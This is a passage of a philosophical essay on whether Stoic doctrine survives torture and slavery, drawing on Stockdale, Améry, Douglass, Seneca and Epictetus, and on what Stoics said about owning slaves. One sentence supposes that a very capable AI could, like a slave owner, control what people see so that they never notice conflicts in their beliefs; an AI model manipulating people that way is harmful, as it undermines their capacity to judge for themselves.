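The prisoners kept some control over what they gave their captors. Stockdale, as their senior officer, ordered them not to bow in public, make broadcasts or admit to crimes until the guards had put them through the ropes again, so that the captors had to work for each concession. He found he could hide information as long as nobody suspected he had it. Forced under torture to name pilots who had resigned in protest at the war, Nels Tanner gave the names Clark Kent, Superman's alter ego, and Ben Casey, a television doctor. After an American newspaper printed the joke and someone sent a copy to Hanoi, the captors tortured Tanner for three days and kept him in leg stocks for 123 days.

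Long isolation may be more dangerous to the will than pain. Howie Rutledge, another of the prisoners, later sent the others a questionnaire for his master's thesis. Men who had spent less than two years alone thought torture wore down a person's purpose more effectively than isolation, while men who had spent longer alone thought the opposite. The second group was small, but its members had long experience of both. Stockdale agreed with them, and said that after three years even a very strong-willed man starts looking for a friend, whatever the friend's nationality or ideology. The prisoner's need for company then changes how he sees his captor, even if the captor threatens nothing.

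In 1969 the guards caught Stockdale with a note that could have led them to his friends. He expected to give up the rest of what he knew under torture the next day, and that night he tried to kill himself. A guard found him in time. According to Diogenes Laertius, the Stoics thought that a wise person might reasonably leave life for the sake of friends, or because of intolerable pain, mutilation or incurable disease. The first reason was roughly Stockdale's. The second is awkward for the Stoics, since it implies that pain can be more than even a wise person should have to bear. A man in irons may also be unable to act on either reason, because doing so depends on his body and his guards.

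Stockdale calls his captivity a test, but it had no comparison group, and he supplies the main evidence against his own conclusion. He never mentioned Stoicism to the other prisoners, and he says those who were coping had each worked out a philosophy of their own. So Epictetus helped Stockdale, but a prisoner could evidently cope without him. Almost all of them did have rank, comrades and a country that wanted them back, all of which Epictetus would have classed as externals.

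Jean Améry had much less help. He was an Austrian writer of partly Jewish descent who had fled to Belgium and joined a small resistance group. The Gestapo arrested him in July 1943 carrying anti-Nazi leaflets, tortured him, and later sent him to Auschwitz. According to Myers's *Jean Améry*, he confessed to everything under torture and made up further crimes, but he knew his comrades only by their aliases. The torturers did not make him believe the crimes he invented, so the second step of Epictetus's argument survives. However, it was the aliases, a precaution his comrades had taken beforehand, that protected them.

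Améry published his essay on torture some twenty years later, in *At the Mind's Limits*. In the extract in *The Experience of Torture* (Améry, 1966), he says he does not know exactly what human dignity is, or whether a person whom the police beat loses it. But he is certain that with the first blow the person loses "trust in the world". He means above all the certainty that other people will respect one's body, and with it one's self. Normally we can also count on help when we are hurt, and this makes up for the injury. A prisoner whom the police are beating cannot expect help, and Améry says that part of the prisoner's life ends there and never comes back.

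Epictetus and Améry disagree partly about what a person is. Epictetus tells the tyrant that he can chain a leg but not the man. Améry writes that the boundaries of his body are the boundaries of his self, so for him a blow to the body is a blow to the person. A Stoic could reply that trust in the world was a mistake, because it relies on other people's conduct, which we don't control. Améry comes close to granting this when he groups such trust with the belief that every event has a cause, which he calls irrational and logically unjustifiable. But people can't do much without that belief, and it would also be very hard to live without any trust in others, as the Stoic reply requires.

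Améry's report about fear is harder for a Stoic to answer. "Whoever was tortured, stays tortured," he writes in the translation on auschwitz.at's *Jean Améry (Hans Mayer)*, and another passage from the book, reproduced on Goodreads' *At the Mind's Limits*, describes the survivor as a defenceless prisoner of fear. Fear that lasts twenty years lasts too long to be the involuntary trembling that Epictetus allows even the wise. If it is a judgment, as Epictetus thinks fear is, the torturers planted it without argument. A Stoic could say that Améry kept renewing the judgment and could in principle have stopped. That may be true, but nothing in Améry's account suggests that he knew how. *Pain as Yardstick* (2016), a close reading of Améry, argues that extreme pain changes the sufferer's whole world by giving it a new measure. If so, torture changes how things seem to the sufferer, and Epictetus's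 argument leaves the will vulnerable to such changes.

### Damage to the mind

The early Stoics disagreed about whether anything could damage a good will. Diogenes Laertius reports that Chrysippus thought a person could lose virtue through drunkenness or melancholy, which ancient doctors considered an illness caused by black bile and closer to madness than to sadness. Cleanthes, who led the school before him, thought nobody could lose virtue, because a wise person's grasp of the truth is too firm.

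Chrysippus was surely right that drink and illness can destroy virtue. The Stoics believed that the mind is physical, a sort of warm breath running through the body, so they had no good reason to think that wine or disease would not affect it. But this means that anyone who can pour wine into a prisoner, keep him awake for a week or hit him on the head can destroy the one thing the Stoics count as good. Epictetus seems to have hoped for something closer to Cleanthes's view that virtue cannot be lost. He wanted advanced students to train until no unexamined impression got past them even when they were asleep, drunk or melancholy, and he imagined someone protesting that this was beyond human power.

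A defender of Epictetus can distinguish between compelling a will and disabling it. Someone who drugs me into a stupor has not made me choose anything, just as someone who kills me has not. This distinction preserves the claim that nobody can compel the will, but it is much less comforting to an enslaved person who hoped that what matters most was beyond the owner's power, because the owner could still disable the will.

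Frederick Douglass described slower damage. Born into slavery in Maryland, he was about sixteen when his owner hired him out for a year to Edward Covey, a poor farmer with a reputation for breaking slaves. In *Narrative of the Life of Frederick Douglass, an American Slave*, Douglass says that Covey whipped him nearly every week for six months and worked everyone from before dawn until after dark. Covey also hid and crept up on the workers, so that they felt he was always there. Douglass says Covey succeeded in breaking him "in body, soul, and spirit". His mind grew sluggish, he lost the wish to read, and he spent his free Sundays under a tree in a stupor. At times he thought of killing himself and Covey.

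Douglass lost the energy to think about anything, though nobody had argued him out of his opinions and he never came to think that Covey was in the right. Epictetus takes that energy for granted in his argument, since a person has to be awake and reasonably well to stop and examine an impression. Covey's methods attacked that ability through exhaustion, pain and constant alarm.

In August Douglass collapsed from the heat while working. Covey kicked him and split his head open with a piece of wood. Douglass walked seven miles to ask his owner for protection, but his owner sent him back. When Covey next tried to tie him up, Douglass took him by the throat, with a spirit he writes he could not explain. They fought for nearly two hours, another enslaved man refused to help Covey, and Covey never whipped Douglass again. Douglass called the fight the turning point of his life as a slave. He resolved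 that however long he might remain "a slave in form", he would never again be "a slave in fact". He was legally enslaved for four more years.

Epictetus would predict much of this. Douglass's legal position had not changed, but he had stopped fearing death, and he let it be known that any white man who wanted to whip him would have to kill him. Because he no longer feared the worst threat, lesser threats no longer controlled him.

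But Douglass recovered by fighting and winning. Améry, too, thought that a victim who can hit back may repair some of the damage, because he reasserts the boundary of his body. For Epictetus, the outcome of the fight should make no difference, since only the decision belonged to Douglass, but Douglass did not experience it that way. He was also no longer a slave "in fact" partly because other people's behaviour changed, and nobody managed to whip him afterwards. Nor did the fight make him content with a slave's life; within two years he was planning an escape.

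### An upbringing in slavery

A person who grows up in slavery may believe that it is her natural place to obey. She has accepted nothing that seems false to her, so the argument about assent doesn't protect her. Chrysippus saw part of the problem. Gellius reports him saying that naturally sound minds get through most of what fate throws at them, while rough and ignorant minds, without support from education, go wrong at the slightest push or at none. He still blames them. Yet children choose neither their nature nor their schooling, and owners usually decided what schooling enslaved children got.

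Epictetus's reply would be that reason can correct itself. A skill such as horsemanship judges only horses, but reason also judges its own earlier judgments, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Used well, it will gradually improve whatever character a person started with, and Epictetus thought this possible even without a teacher. This is a good answer to the charge that upbringing settles everything, but it gives less assurance that any particular person will improve. By his own account, people give up a belief when they notice that it conflicts with something else they hold. An owner who controls what enslaved people see and hear can keep them from noticing the conflict, and so could any other persuader with that control, including a very capable AI.

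Douglass watched slaveholders do this. Between Christmas and New Year they gave their slaves a holiday and encouraged them to spend it drunk, sometimes betting on who could drink the most whisky. He thought the aim was to disgust them with freedom by showing them only its abuse. By the end of the week, many concluded that liberty was little better than slavery, and that they might as well be slaves to a man as to rum. In *Discourses* 4.1, Epictetus describes a freedman who similarly finds his new masters worse than the old one, and offers this as a lesson about desire. Douglass believed that the slaveholders had deliberately led their slaves to much the same thought.

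The arrangement did not work on everyone. The following year Douglass taught reading on Sundays at the house of a free Black man, and at one time he had more than forty pupils, who risked thirty-nine lashes each time they came. He says their minds had been starved, but they wished to learn, which supports Epictetus's view that the capacity for self-correction is very hard to remove. White churchmen had earlier broken up a Sabbath school at St Michael's with sticks and stones. They seem to have thought that they could control enslaved people's wills as long as those people could not read.

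### What survivors can report

All three men wrote or spoke long after the events, Stockdale more than twenty years later, Améry about as many, and Douglass twelve. Memory slips over such intervals. The *Narrative* dates Douglass's arrival at Covey's farm to January 1833, while his second autobiography, *My Bondage and My Freedom*, dates it to January 1834. The men also had purposes beyond recording what happened. Douglass published the first book at the Anti-Slavery Office in Boston as part of a campaign, and a story in which a slave becomes a man served that campaign well. Stockdale liked a good story too, and he fills the gap in Epictetus's early life with a journey to Rome in chains and an auction at which Epictetus stood on the block with a shattered knee.

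None of this gives much reason to doubt the main events. The most believable parts are those that go against the speaker's interest. Stockdale admired Epictetus and had commanded the prisoners, yet he told his audience that the ropes produced correct answers. Douglass wanted readers to respect him, but he told them that Covey had broken him.

The reports are weaker evidence about the will itself. A man in agony cannot observe whether he assented before he spoke, and twenty years later he will probably describe it in the terms of whatever philosophy he holds by then. Stockdale had been reading Epictetus for three years before his capture, so he was likely to find assent and shame where Epictetus said they would be.

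The witnesses were also unusual people. Epictetus makes a claim about every human will. No number of resilient prisoners could establish it, but if someone had permanently destroyed even one person's will, that would count heavily against the comfort people take from the claim. A person in that condition could not have written a book about it. Stockdale thought that several prisoners died because their torturers went too far, and those prisoners never lectured about their captivity. Covey had bought one slave of his own, a woman of about twenty named Caroline, to breed from her. He shut her up every night with a married man he had hired for the year, and she had twins. Douglass gives her a single paragraph and does not report what she thought.

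## What worth an enslaved person keeps

The Stoic claim has to apply to Caroline, the woman Covey bought to breed from. It could mean that she still had reason and a will, and that this alone made her the equal of anyone, Covey included. This is worth of capacity, which a being has just by having reason and a will. The claim could also mean that she could still be a good person, whatever Covey did to her. This is worth of character, which a person gains or loses by using the will well or badly.

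Stoic writers rarely distinguish worth of capacity from worth of character. Everyone with a working mind has worth of capacity, however badly they live. But worth of character is easy to lose, and on the strict Stoic view hardly anyone has ever had it in full.

### The dignity of having reason

Cicero gives one of the clearest ancient statements of worth of capacity in *On Duties*, written in 44 BCE and based largely on a lost work by the Stoic Panaetius. He reminds readers how far human nature surpasses that of cattle. Animals feel only pleasure and rush towards it, he says, while a human mind grows by learning and thinking. He then speaks of the excellence and *dignitas*, the usual word for rank, of the nature all human beings share.

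Cicero goes on to describe four roles that each person plays, which the philosopher Melissa Merritt summarizes in *Everyone has a price at which he sells himself*, an essay on Epictetus and Kant. We all share the first role because we all have reason. The second comes from our individual talents, the third from circumstances such as birth into a noble family or into slavery, and the fourth from the career we choose. Slavery is therefore a circumstance that happens to someone who already has the first role.

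Cicero uses this dignity to regulate the conduct of the person who has it. He thinks anyone who keeps it in mind will see that a life of luxury is shameful. He does not argue here, as modern declarations of human rights do, that other people owe something to a being with such a nature. A few lines earlier, he remarks that some people are human in name only because they live like cattle, which casts doubt on whether every human being has the dignity of human nature.

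Epictetus makes the same two points in one short talk. He says that all human beings are children of God, and that anyone who really believed this would never think meanly of himself. If Caesar adopted you, he says, nobody could bear your arrogance, so why does being a son of Zeus not make you proud? Elsewhere he calls slaves their owners' brothers for the same reason. But in the same short talk he adds that we are also related to the animals through our bodies, and that most people lean toward that kinship. Some become as treacherous as wolves, some become as savage as lions, and most become foxes or something worse.

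A famous passage of Seneca also seems at first to be about worth that rests on a person's capacities. In *On Siren Songs*, his thirty-first letter to his friend Lucilius, Seneca tells him that nature has given him gifts that can raise him level with God, provided he does not abandon them. Neither money nor a crowd of slaves carrying his litter will raise him, because God owns nothing and carries everything himself. Lucilius needs a soul that is upright, good and great, and a Roman knight, a freedman or a slave can have such a soul. Seneca calls these ranks mere titles that ambition or injustice created.

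Seneca says here only that a slave could have a godlike soul, not that every slave has one. Ally Carkin and Jacques Bailly explain in their commentary on the Latin text, *Epistulae Morales ad Lucilium XXXI*, that the soul in question is the virtuous one, which anyone can attain. The passage is therefore about equal access to worth of character. Worth of capacity appears earlier in the letter, in the gifts that nature gave Lucilius, which Seneca thinks a person can waste.

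### Turning into a wolf

Epictetus regards the loss of character as the most serious damage a person can suffer. He asks why we count it as a loss when someone loses money, or skill in grammar or music, but not when they lose honour, decency and gentleness. In *Discourses* 4.1 he says that the damaged person is the one who has turned from a human being into a wolf or a wasp. In another talk he says that gluttons and lechers turn into cattle, and quarrelsome or violent people into wild beasts, some large and others small and spiteful.

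He explains the change by comparing character to a skill. A carpenter keeps up his craft by building, and a grammarian who lets himself write ungrammatically gradually ruins his. In the same way, a person stays faithful by acting faithfully, and each act of bad faith weakens that character.

If people literally stopped being human when they behaved badly, worth of capacity would not be secure. An owner could say that his slaves had become animals by lying and stealing, and that he could therefore treat them as animals. Epictetus directs these remarks at prosperous students and never uses them to justify mistreating anyone, but others could use his language that way.

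Epictetus is better read as saying that vice destroys worth of character but leaves worth of capacity in place. A wolf cannot be treacherous, because it never gave its word. Only a being with reason can break faith, so calling someone treacherous implies that he still has reason and is misusing it. Epictetus says that a man who sees he is contradicting himself and doesn't care has lost his sense of shame, but that his reason has been "brutalised" rather than cut off. Merritt thinks Epictetus nevertheless allowed that someone could, over many years, completely destroy the disposition to care about himself as a rational being. Such a man could still reason, but he would no longer object to how he used that ability.

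### The chamber pot

Epictetus's most direct discussion of what a slave is worth uses the example of holding a chamber pot. Thomas Wentworth Higginson's 1890 translation, *The Works of Epictetus*, has "menial office" instead. Epictetus first observes that people can bear almost anything they think reasonable. Spartan boys put up with whipping once they had learned to see a point in it. But people disagree about what is reasonable, partly because they have different ideas of themselves. One slave finds it reasonable to hold the pot for his master, because he considers only the beating and loss of food he will face if he refuses. Someone else finds it unbearable to hold the pot, or even to have another person hold it for him.

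Epictetus then imagines someone asking him whether to hold the pot. He answers that eating is better than going hungry and that being whipped is worse than not being whipped, so the questioner should hold it if he judges by those measures. The questioner objects that it would be unworthy of him. Epictetus replies that the questioner must consider that himself, since only he knows himself and the price at which he sells himself. He adds that different people sell themselves at different prices.

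Merritt explains the reply through the Stoic theory of action. Whenever I act, I have accepted that this is the appropriate thing for me to do. That judgment includes some estimate of who I am, which nobody else can make for me. For Epictetus, the self that makes this estimate is the will. I sell myself when I use my will in a way that degrades it, by treating externals as what matters, and I keep myself when I use it as a trustworthy and self-respecting person would. Strictly speaking, an action is this use of the will, not the movement of the hands. Merritt concludes that for Epictetus no bodily act is degrading in itself, and points out that Epictetus never says holding the pot is degrading.

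Merritt reads the remark about prices as a jab at the student, who says the task is beneath him but may well do worse things for a dinner invitation. Epictetus's next example is Florus, a senator wondering whether to act in one of Nero's shows. Florus finds the idea humiliating but is about to agree, since he could be beheaded for refusing. He asks Agrippinus, the Stoic who later went to dine at Aricia, and Agrippinus tells him to go ahead. When Florus asks why Agrippinus isn't going himself, Agrippinus replies that he doesn't even consider it, because a man who starts calculating the value of externals is close to forgetting his own character.

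An example Merritt takes from Seneca shows how much can depend on the judgment behind an act. Caligula executed the son of a Roman knight named Pastor because of the young man's beautiful hair, then invited Pastor to dinner and had him drink a toast. Pastor drank it to protect his other son. A flatterer might have made the same gesture, but Merritt thinks Pastor showed a peculiar self-mastery. The same is true of a slave who holds a chamber pot so that his owner will not turn on his family. An observer who sees only the act cannot tell whether, or how far, he has compromised himself.

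I find this the most humane part of Epictetus's doctrine, because it refuses to rank people by their work.

Everyone Epictetus goes on to admire in this talk, though, is a free man who refused something. Agrippinus compares himself to the purple thread in a toga, which makes the rest of the cloth beautiful, and leaves Florus to be an ordinary white thread. The only slave in the talk is the man with the pot. Epictetus may think a slave can be purple too, but he gives no example.

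Being willing to die rather than compromise doesn't prove virtue either. Epictetus praises a wrestler who died because he would not let a surgeon remove his diseased genitals. He says the wrestler acted as a man and as someone who had competed at Olympia. Merritt doubts that this is quite the standard set by Socrates. This doubt seems right, because a vain person can refuse to compromise as firmly as a wise one.

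People can also value themselves too little because nobody has told them their worth, or because they were taught to. An owner might bring up an enslaved child to think she is fit only for carrying pots. Her worth of capacity is the same as anyone's, but she will find it harder to develop the self-respect on which, for Epictetus, good character depends.

### The Spartan boy

In his seventy-seventh letter, *On Taking One's Own Life*, Seneca tells the story of a captured Spartan boy who kept shouting in his own dialect that he would not be a slave. The first time his captors gave him a degrading job, fetching a chamber pot, he smashed his head against a wall and died. Seneca asks how anyone can still be a slave when freedom is so close, and whether his reader would not rather see his own son die like that than grow old through weakness.

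Seneca uses the boy to argue against the fear of death, and he is a striking example for that purpose. But the story conflicts with Stoic theory as an account of what slavery does to a person's worth. If carrying a pot is an external, it could not have made the boy any worse, and he died to avoid something that was not an evil. Seneca also insults everyone who did carry the pot, because his question implies that they remained slaves for lack of a child's courage. Many of them were probably staying alive for the sake of other people.

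The boy had also learned in Sparta that some work was beneath him. A large subject population there, the helots, did the work that citizens despised. His refusal may have expressed contempt for slaves as much as love of freedom.

Epictetus might not have condemned the Spartan boy for giving up his life. Stephens (2019) notes in *Stoic Lessons in Liberation* that Epictetus praises lions and birds that starve themselves rather than live in a cage. Epictetus would probably have asked what the boy thought he was protecting. If it was his rank as a Spartan, he died for an external. If he believed that obedience would gradually turn him into someone who would do anything he was told, he had a better reason, though he might have waited to see whether that was true.

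### Whether a slave can do his master a favour

Seneca takes a very different view of slaves in *On Benefits*, a treatise on giving and gratitude. The Stoic Hecaton had asked whether a slave can give his master a benefit. Some people said no, because a benefit is something the giver could have withheld. They argued that a slave has no right to refuse, so he is only obeying and nobody owes him thanks.

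Seneca answers first that a benefit depends on the giver's intention, not his status. He then points out that a soldier is under his general's authority and a subject under his king's. If fear of punishment prevented a slave from doing anything that deserved thanks, it would prevent them too, yet everyone agrees that a soldier can do his general a favour. A slave can be just, brave and generous, and giving benefits is part of being virtuous. Seneca writes that "virtue closes the door to no man" and names the freedman, the slave, the king and the exile among those it admits.

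Seneca also answers the objection on its own terms. There are many things the law neither requires a slave to do nor forbids. Chrysippus had defined a slave as a hired worker for life, and a hired worker who does more than he agreed to do has given something. If a slave had every right to refuse what he did, Seneca says, his master should be grateful. He adds that slaves can refuse some orders too, since they will not help with treason or crime. That is too optimistic about what a frightened person will do, but it shows that he did not think of a slave as a tool.

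One of his examples also involves a chamber pot. Under the emperor Tiberius, a man named Paulus got drunk at a dinner while wearing a ring with the emperor's portrait on it, and picked up a pot. His slave saw that an informer was setting a trap and slipped the ring off his master's hand. The informer called the guests to witness that the emperor's image had touched something foul, which was enough for a charge of treason, but the slave showed them that the ring was on his own finger.

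During the siege of Grumentum, two slaves deserted to the enemy. When the town fell, they ran to their old house and drove their mistress out, telling anyone who asked that she had been a cruel owner and that they were taking her away to punish her. They hid her until the soldiers had calmed down, then put themselves back in her power, and she immediately freed them both.

These stories make it hard to deny that slaves can have worth of character, and Seneca concludes that in such cases one human being receives a benefit from another. But the stories show only the virtues that suit an owner. In nearly every one, a slave risks himself for the person who owns him, and Seneca does not include anyone who bravely helped a fellow slave escape. He also says he argues the point about slaves partly so that he can make the same claim for sons, who he thinks can do more for their fathers than their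 fathers did for them.

His argument that the human mind would have no security if fortune could take virtue away is weak, because it only gives us a reason to hope that virtue is safe. His argument that slavery does not reach the whole person, because the master buys only the body, is stronger. Even so, virtue can be open to everyone without being equally easy for everyone to reach. Epictetus admits that people differ in natural talent. He says that not all horses are fast and that he may never equal Socrates, but that this is no reason to stop looking after himself.

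### Four people on two scales

Suppose a slave is holding the chamber pot at a dinner, and a student of philosophy at the table says he would die before doing that. The host is a consul who takes bribes, and the guest of honour is a tyrant who has people killed for speaking freely.

They are all equal in worth of capacity, because each of them can examine an impression and accept or reject it. The tyrant has as much of this worth as the slave, whatever he has done. Anyone who uses the doctrine to defend the slave has to accept that it covers the tyrant as well.

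They probably differ in worth of character, but we cannot tell how from where they sit. If the slave holds the pot because the task hurts nobody and he would rather not be whipped, he has done nothing wrong. If he would also betray an innocent friend to avoid the whip, he gives up his integrity too easily. The student may be harder to corrupt, or he may only think he is. If he spends the evening flattering the consul in the hope of a post, he has given up for a post the integrity he would not give up for a dinner. The consul has let money decide what is just. In Epictetus's view, the tyrant has damaged himself most, even though he is the only person in the room whom nobody can punish.

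The stricter early Stoics held that nobody is partly wise, so they would not have allowed so many gradations. In their view, unless the slave is wise, he and the tyrant are both foolish and bad. As a teacher, Epictetus needed a scale on which people could move, and his talk of higher and lower prices gives him one. Stephens similarly describes self-respect in Epictetus as something a person earns gradually by becoming more virtuous.

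The example also shows why it is risky to speak of "full worth" without saying which kind. The comforting version of the Stoic claim is that every enslaved person has the best thing anyone can have, and that no owner can take it. Neither reason and will nor good character fits this description. Every enslaved adult with a sound mind has reason and will, and a sale does not remove them, but they are not the best thing anyone can have, since people can misuse them, as the consul does. The Stoics do think good character is the best thing anyone can have, but most people, slave or free, do not have it. The comforting claim sounds convincing because it treats worth of character, which few people achieve, as if it were as secure as worth of capacity, which everyone has.

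A Stoic who gives up that version can still keep much of the claim. Enslaved people are their owners' equals in worth of capacity. Being owned does not by itself make anyone a worse person, and an owner cannot make a slave wicked simply by giving orders. Knowing this may really help someone who has absorbed the contempt of a whole society. But she may still have lost important things: the schooling, company and rest that would have helped her to become good.

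In 1793 Kant took over part of this and made the capacity more secure. In *Religion within the Boundaries of Reason Alone* he quotes a British politician's remark that every man has his price, and leaves each reader to decide whether it is true of him. Merritt argues that Kant learned this method from Epictetus, along with the idea that self-respect is a kind of reverence for one's own rational nature. Kant agreed that people corrupt themselves and then hide it from themselves, but he denied that anyone could destroy the basic disposition to respond to morality, because a person without it could never become good again. His version gives even the worst person a worth that cannot be lost, but it depends on the idea that morality gives us a kind of personhood beyond the natural world. No Stoic believed in that, since the Stoics held that reason is itself part of nature.

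### Who is left out

The Stoics attributed this worth to enslaved people because they have the capacity to reason, and denied it to every being without that capacity. Cicero explains human dignity by contrasting us with cattle, and Epictetus says that animals use impressions without understanding them. An animal can suffer under an owner, but on this account it lacks the kind of worth that an enslaved person keeps.

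Human infants are in much the same position. The Stoics thought people acquire reason as they grow up, and ancient reports put its completion at about age seven or about fourteen. Seneca argued that his father did him no great favour by begetting him, since he was then "a creature without reason and a burden to others", and flies and worms have the gift of life too. If worth depends on having reason, Caroline's twins, who were born into slavery, did not yet have whatever worth their mother kept.

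A Stoic could reply that infants have this worth because they are already developing naturally towards reason. This would cover most children, but it changes the claim by giving worth to beings that will have reason as well as those that already have it. It would not cover people whose cognitive impairments are so severe that they will never reason in the Stoic sense, and it would not clearly cover an adult who permanently loses her reason through illness or a head injury.

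The Stoics did have reasons to care for such people. Epictetus rebuked the magistrate who ran away from his sick daughter, and in old age he took in a child himself. He also said that sheep and wolves do not desert their young, though some human beings do. These reasons rest on the adult's natural affection and on what it means to be a good father. They are grounds for a parent not to abandon a child, but they do not establish what the child is worth when no parent is there, as with any infant an owner chose to sell.

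## What the Stoics said and did about owning slaves

No surviving Stoic text calls for an end to slavery, and none tells owners in general to free their slaves. Several passages criticize owning people, or seem to, but most are only a sentence or two long, and modern readers have inferred a lot from them. The record covers nearly five centuries, from Zeno's school in Athens to the reign of Marcus Aurelius.

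### The early Stoics

Aristotle, writing a generation before Zeno, defended slavery in the *Politics*. He argued that some people differ from others as much as the body differs from the soul, that physical work is the best they can offer, and that they are better off under a master. But some Greeks had already objected to slavery before Zeno began to teach. Alcidamas, a teacher of rhetoric, had said that God left everyone free and that nature made nobody a slave, and Aristotle mentions people who thought slavery unjust because it rests on force.

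Chrysippus defined a slave as a hired worker for life. A hired worker is separated from his employer by an arrangement between them, and the two may have exactly the same nature. For this reason, according to Robertson, interpreters usually take the definition as a rejection of Aristotle. That inference is reasonable but uncertain, because Seneca quotes the definition in a discussion of favours and nobody knows what Chrysippus was discussing when he wrote it.

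The definition also makes slavery sound better than it was, because a hired worker agrees to the job, draws wages and can leave when the work is done. In *On Duties*, Cicero approves of the advice to treat slaves like hired workers, which means demanding their labour and giving them what they are due. An owner who followed this advice would feed his slaves properly but still own them. Joly, in *Estoicismo e escravidão no pensamento de Sêneca*, argues that the Stoics never broke completely with Aristotle, because they kept his idea of the slave as an instrument and a part of the master's body.

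The best evidence that the early Stoics condemned slave-owning is a remark in Diogenes Laertius, following the three meanings of slavery, that mastership, the counterpart of legal slavery, is also *phaulē*, or bad. Robertson points out that the Greek word for mastership, *despoteia*, means owning slaves, and that the same chapter uses *phaulos* about eighteen times as a synonym for vice. He consulted Christopher Gill, who agreed that the passage appears to call slave-ownership itself bad, though he found this surprising in an ancient author. John Sellars, whom he also consulted, said more cautiously that one might expect the Stoics to attack slavery as unjust, given their belief that all human beings are fellow citizens. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci had written that no Stoic questioned slavery, but he later extended his article to take account of the passage.

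On a weaker reading, the remark could mean only that mastership is the kind of power bad people exercise, since the Stoics called everyone who is not wise *phaulos* (bad). *Epictetus, Stoicism, and Slavery* (Funk, 2011) quotes Peter Garnsey's translation, "despotism, which is a bad state", which sounds more like a style of government than a title to property. In the next sentence, Diogenes Laertius says that the wise are kings and that kingship is unaccountable rule, so the Stoics evidently accepted such power if the right person held it. They were not being soft-hearted either, since Diogenes adds a few lines later that the wise never relax a legal penalty or think a punishment too severe.

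Robertson's reading is still more natural, because the text pairs mastership with slavery in the sense of ownership. But the condemnation takes up half a sentence in a summary written some five hundred years after Zeno, and it includes no argument and no guidance for owners.

Diogenes Laertius attributes the doctrine only to "they", but later admirers credited it to Zeno. The French historian Jacques François Denis did so in 1879 and took it to cover slaves acquired by conquest and by purchase. The American freethinker Robert Ingersoll then printed it as a direct quotation, in which Zeno declares that the title to a slave is bad either way and that slaveholders "look down into the pit". Robertson, who traces this history, thinks the part about the pit comes from Epictetus, who lived almost four centuries after Zeno.

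Robertson infers that the ideal city in Zeno's lost *Republic* had no slaves. Plutarch says the book's main principle was that all people should form one community, like a herd grazing a common pasture. Robertson argues that people who share everything as equals cannot own each other, and that a city without law courts could not enforce ownership anyway. He also cites the satirist Lucian, who describes a Stoic ideal city that admits slaves as citizens and has no words for "bond" and "free". Robertson acknowledges that no surviving fragment of the *Republic* mentions slaves.

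He is probably right about the ideal city. But Zeno reportedly counted only good people as citizens, and in a city where everybody is wise, nobody would be enslaved or want to enslave anyone. The ideal city therefore doesn't settle what an ordinary Athenian should do about the people he has bought.

Two anecdotes show Zeno dealing with slaves. In one, he sees bruises on an acquaintance's slave and tells the owner, "I see the imprints of your anger." In the other, he is beating a slave for theft. The man pleads that it was his fate to steal, and Zeno replies that it was his fate to be beaten too. Zeno may not have owned the man he was beating. Robertson observes that the text has "a slave", not "his slave", and Seneca says that Zeno owned no slaves.

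### Posidonius and Hecato

Two Stoics of the following period, both pupils of Panaetius, wrote about slavery in ways that suited owners better. Posidonius, a historian and philosopher, taught on Rhodes in the first century BCE. In a passage that the later writer Athenaeus preserves, he says that many people too weak-minded to manage their own lives enter the service of cleverer people, who look after them in return. His example is the Mariandynians, who lived around the Greek city of Heraclea on the Black Sea. They promised to serve the Heracleots permanently, on condition that the Heracleots provided for them and that nobody sold them outside the territory.

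Robertson suggests that Posidonius revived the idea of natural slavery. Posidonius did revive part of it, because he thinks a weaker mind gains from serving a stronger one. But Aristotle's natural slave does not negotiate, whereas the Mariandynians obtained sensible terms, including a ban on selling them abroad, so they were not obviously feeble-minded. Posidonius was also explaining the history of one people, and he may not have meant to justify the sale of captives in a Roman market.

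Posidonius blamed the great slave revolt in Sicily in the 130s BCE on the cruelty of a landowner named Damophilus. Diodorus, whose account historians usually trace to Posidonius, says that the rebels killed Damophilus but escorted his daughter to safety because she had been kind to the slaves. An owner would learn from the story to treat slaves decently, partly out of prudence.

Hecato, the Stoic who asked whether a slave can do his master a favour, also wrote a work on duties full of hard cases. Cicero reports two of them. In the first, grain is very expensive, and Hecato asks whether a good man may let his slaves go hungry. Cicero says that Hecato argued both sides but in the end decided by the owner's advantage rather than by humanity. In the second, a ship in a storm must lighten its load, and Hecato asks whether the owner should throw overboard a costly horse or a cheap slave. Cicero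 comments that property pulls one way and humanity the other, but does not say what Hecato answered.

Hecato may have chosen the case because it is shocking, as teachers of ethics still do, but he did think the price of a horse was relevant. The question should be easy on Stoic principles, because the horse and its price are both externals, the slave has reason, and the Stoics denied that human beings could owe animals anything as a matter of right. A leading Stoic treated it as a problem anyway, which suggests that the theory had done little to change how slave owners thought.

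### Seneca's forty-seventh letter

The longest Stoic discussion of how to treat slaves is a letter that Seneca wrote to Lucilius in the 60s CE. Seneca is pleased to hear that Lucilius lives on friendly terms with his slaves. He answers the objection that these people are slaves by calling them human beings, companions and humble friends, and also fellow slaves, since fortune has the same power over everyone. He describes a rich man who gorges himself while his slaves stand around him all night, hungry and silent, and are whipped if they cough. He also attacks the proverb that a man has as many enemies as he has slaves, arguing that masters make their slaves into enemies.

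Seneca tells the owner to include a slave in his conversations and plans, in a translation on the classics site Sententiae Antiquae (*The Home as a Microcosm of the State*, 2021). He expects fashionable men to shout that nothing could be more disgraceful, and says he catches these same men kissing the hands of other people's slaves. He reminds them that their ancestors called the master "father of the family" and the slaves members of the household. He wants owners to choose their dinner companions by character instead of by job, and to correct slaves with words, because he says whips are for animals.

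Much of Seneca's letter depends on the thought that the reader could be enslaved too. Sententiae Antiquae's *Human Fortune and Slavery* (2023) translates a passage about men of high birth who were on their way to the senate when a military disaster ruined them. One ended up as a shepherd and another guarding a cottage. Seneca tells a reader who says he has no master that he is still young and may have one yet. Hecuba, Croesus and Plato all became slaves late in life. This is an effective way to frighten a proud man into treating his slaves better, but it gives him no reason to think that anybody's enslavement is unjust, only that it is bad luck.

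Partway through this discussion, Seneca says he does not want to take on the huge subject of the treatment of slaves, towards whom he says Romans are extremely arrogant, cruel and insulting. He then gives his core advice, which is to live with your inferior as you would want your superior to live with you. Robertson is tempted to read Seneca's reluctance as a sign that he saw the conflict between Stoic ethics and Roman society and did not want to cause trouble.

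The Latin, in Sententiae Antiquae's *Seneca on the Treatment of Slaves* (2018), gives that reading little support. Seneca puts aside the subject *de usu servorum*, the use or handling of slaves, and declines to go on at length about how badly Romans treat them. He does not raise the question there of whether Romans may own them. In a later passage, he imagines someone accusing him of offering slaves the cap of liberty, which freed slaves wore, and of pulling masters down from their position, because he said that slaves should respect their masters rather than fear them. He replies that respect is enough for a god, so it should be enough for a master, and does not argue that any slaves should be freed.

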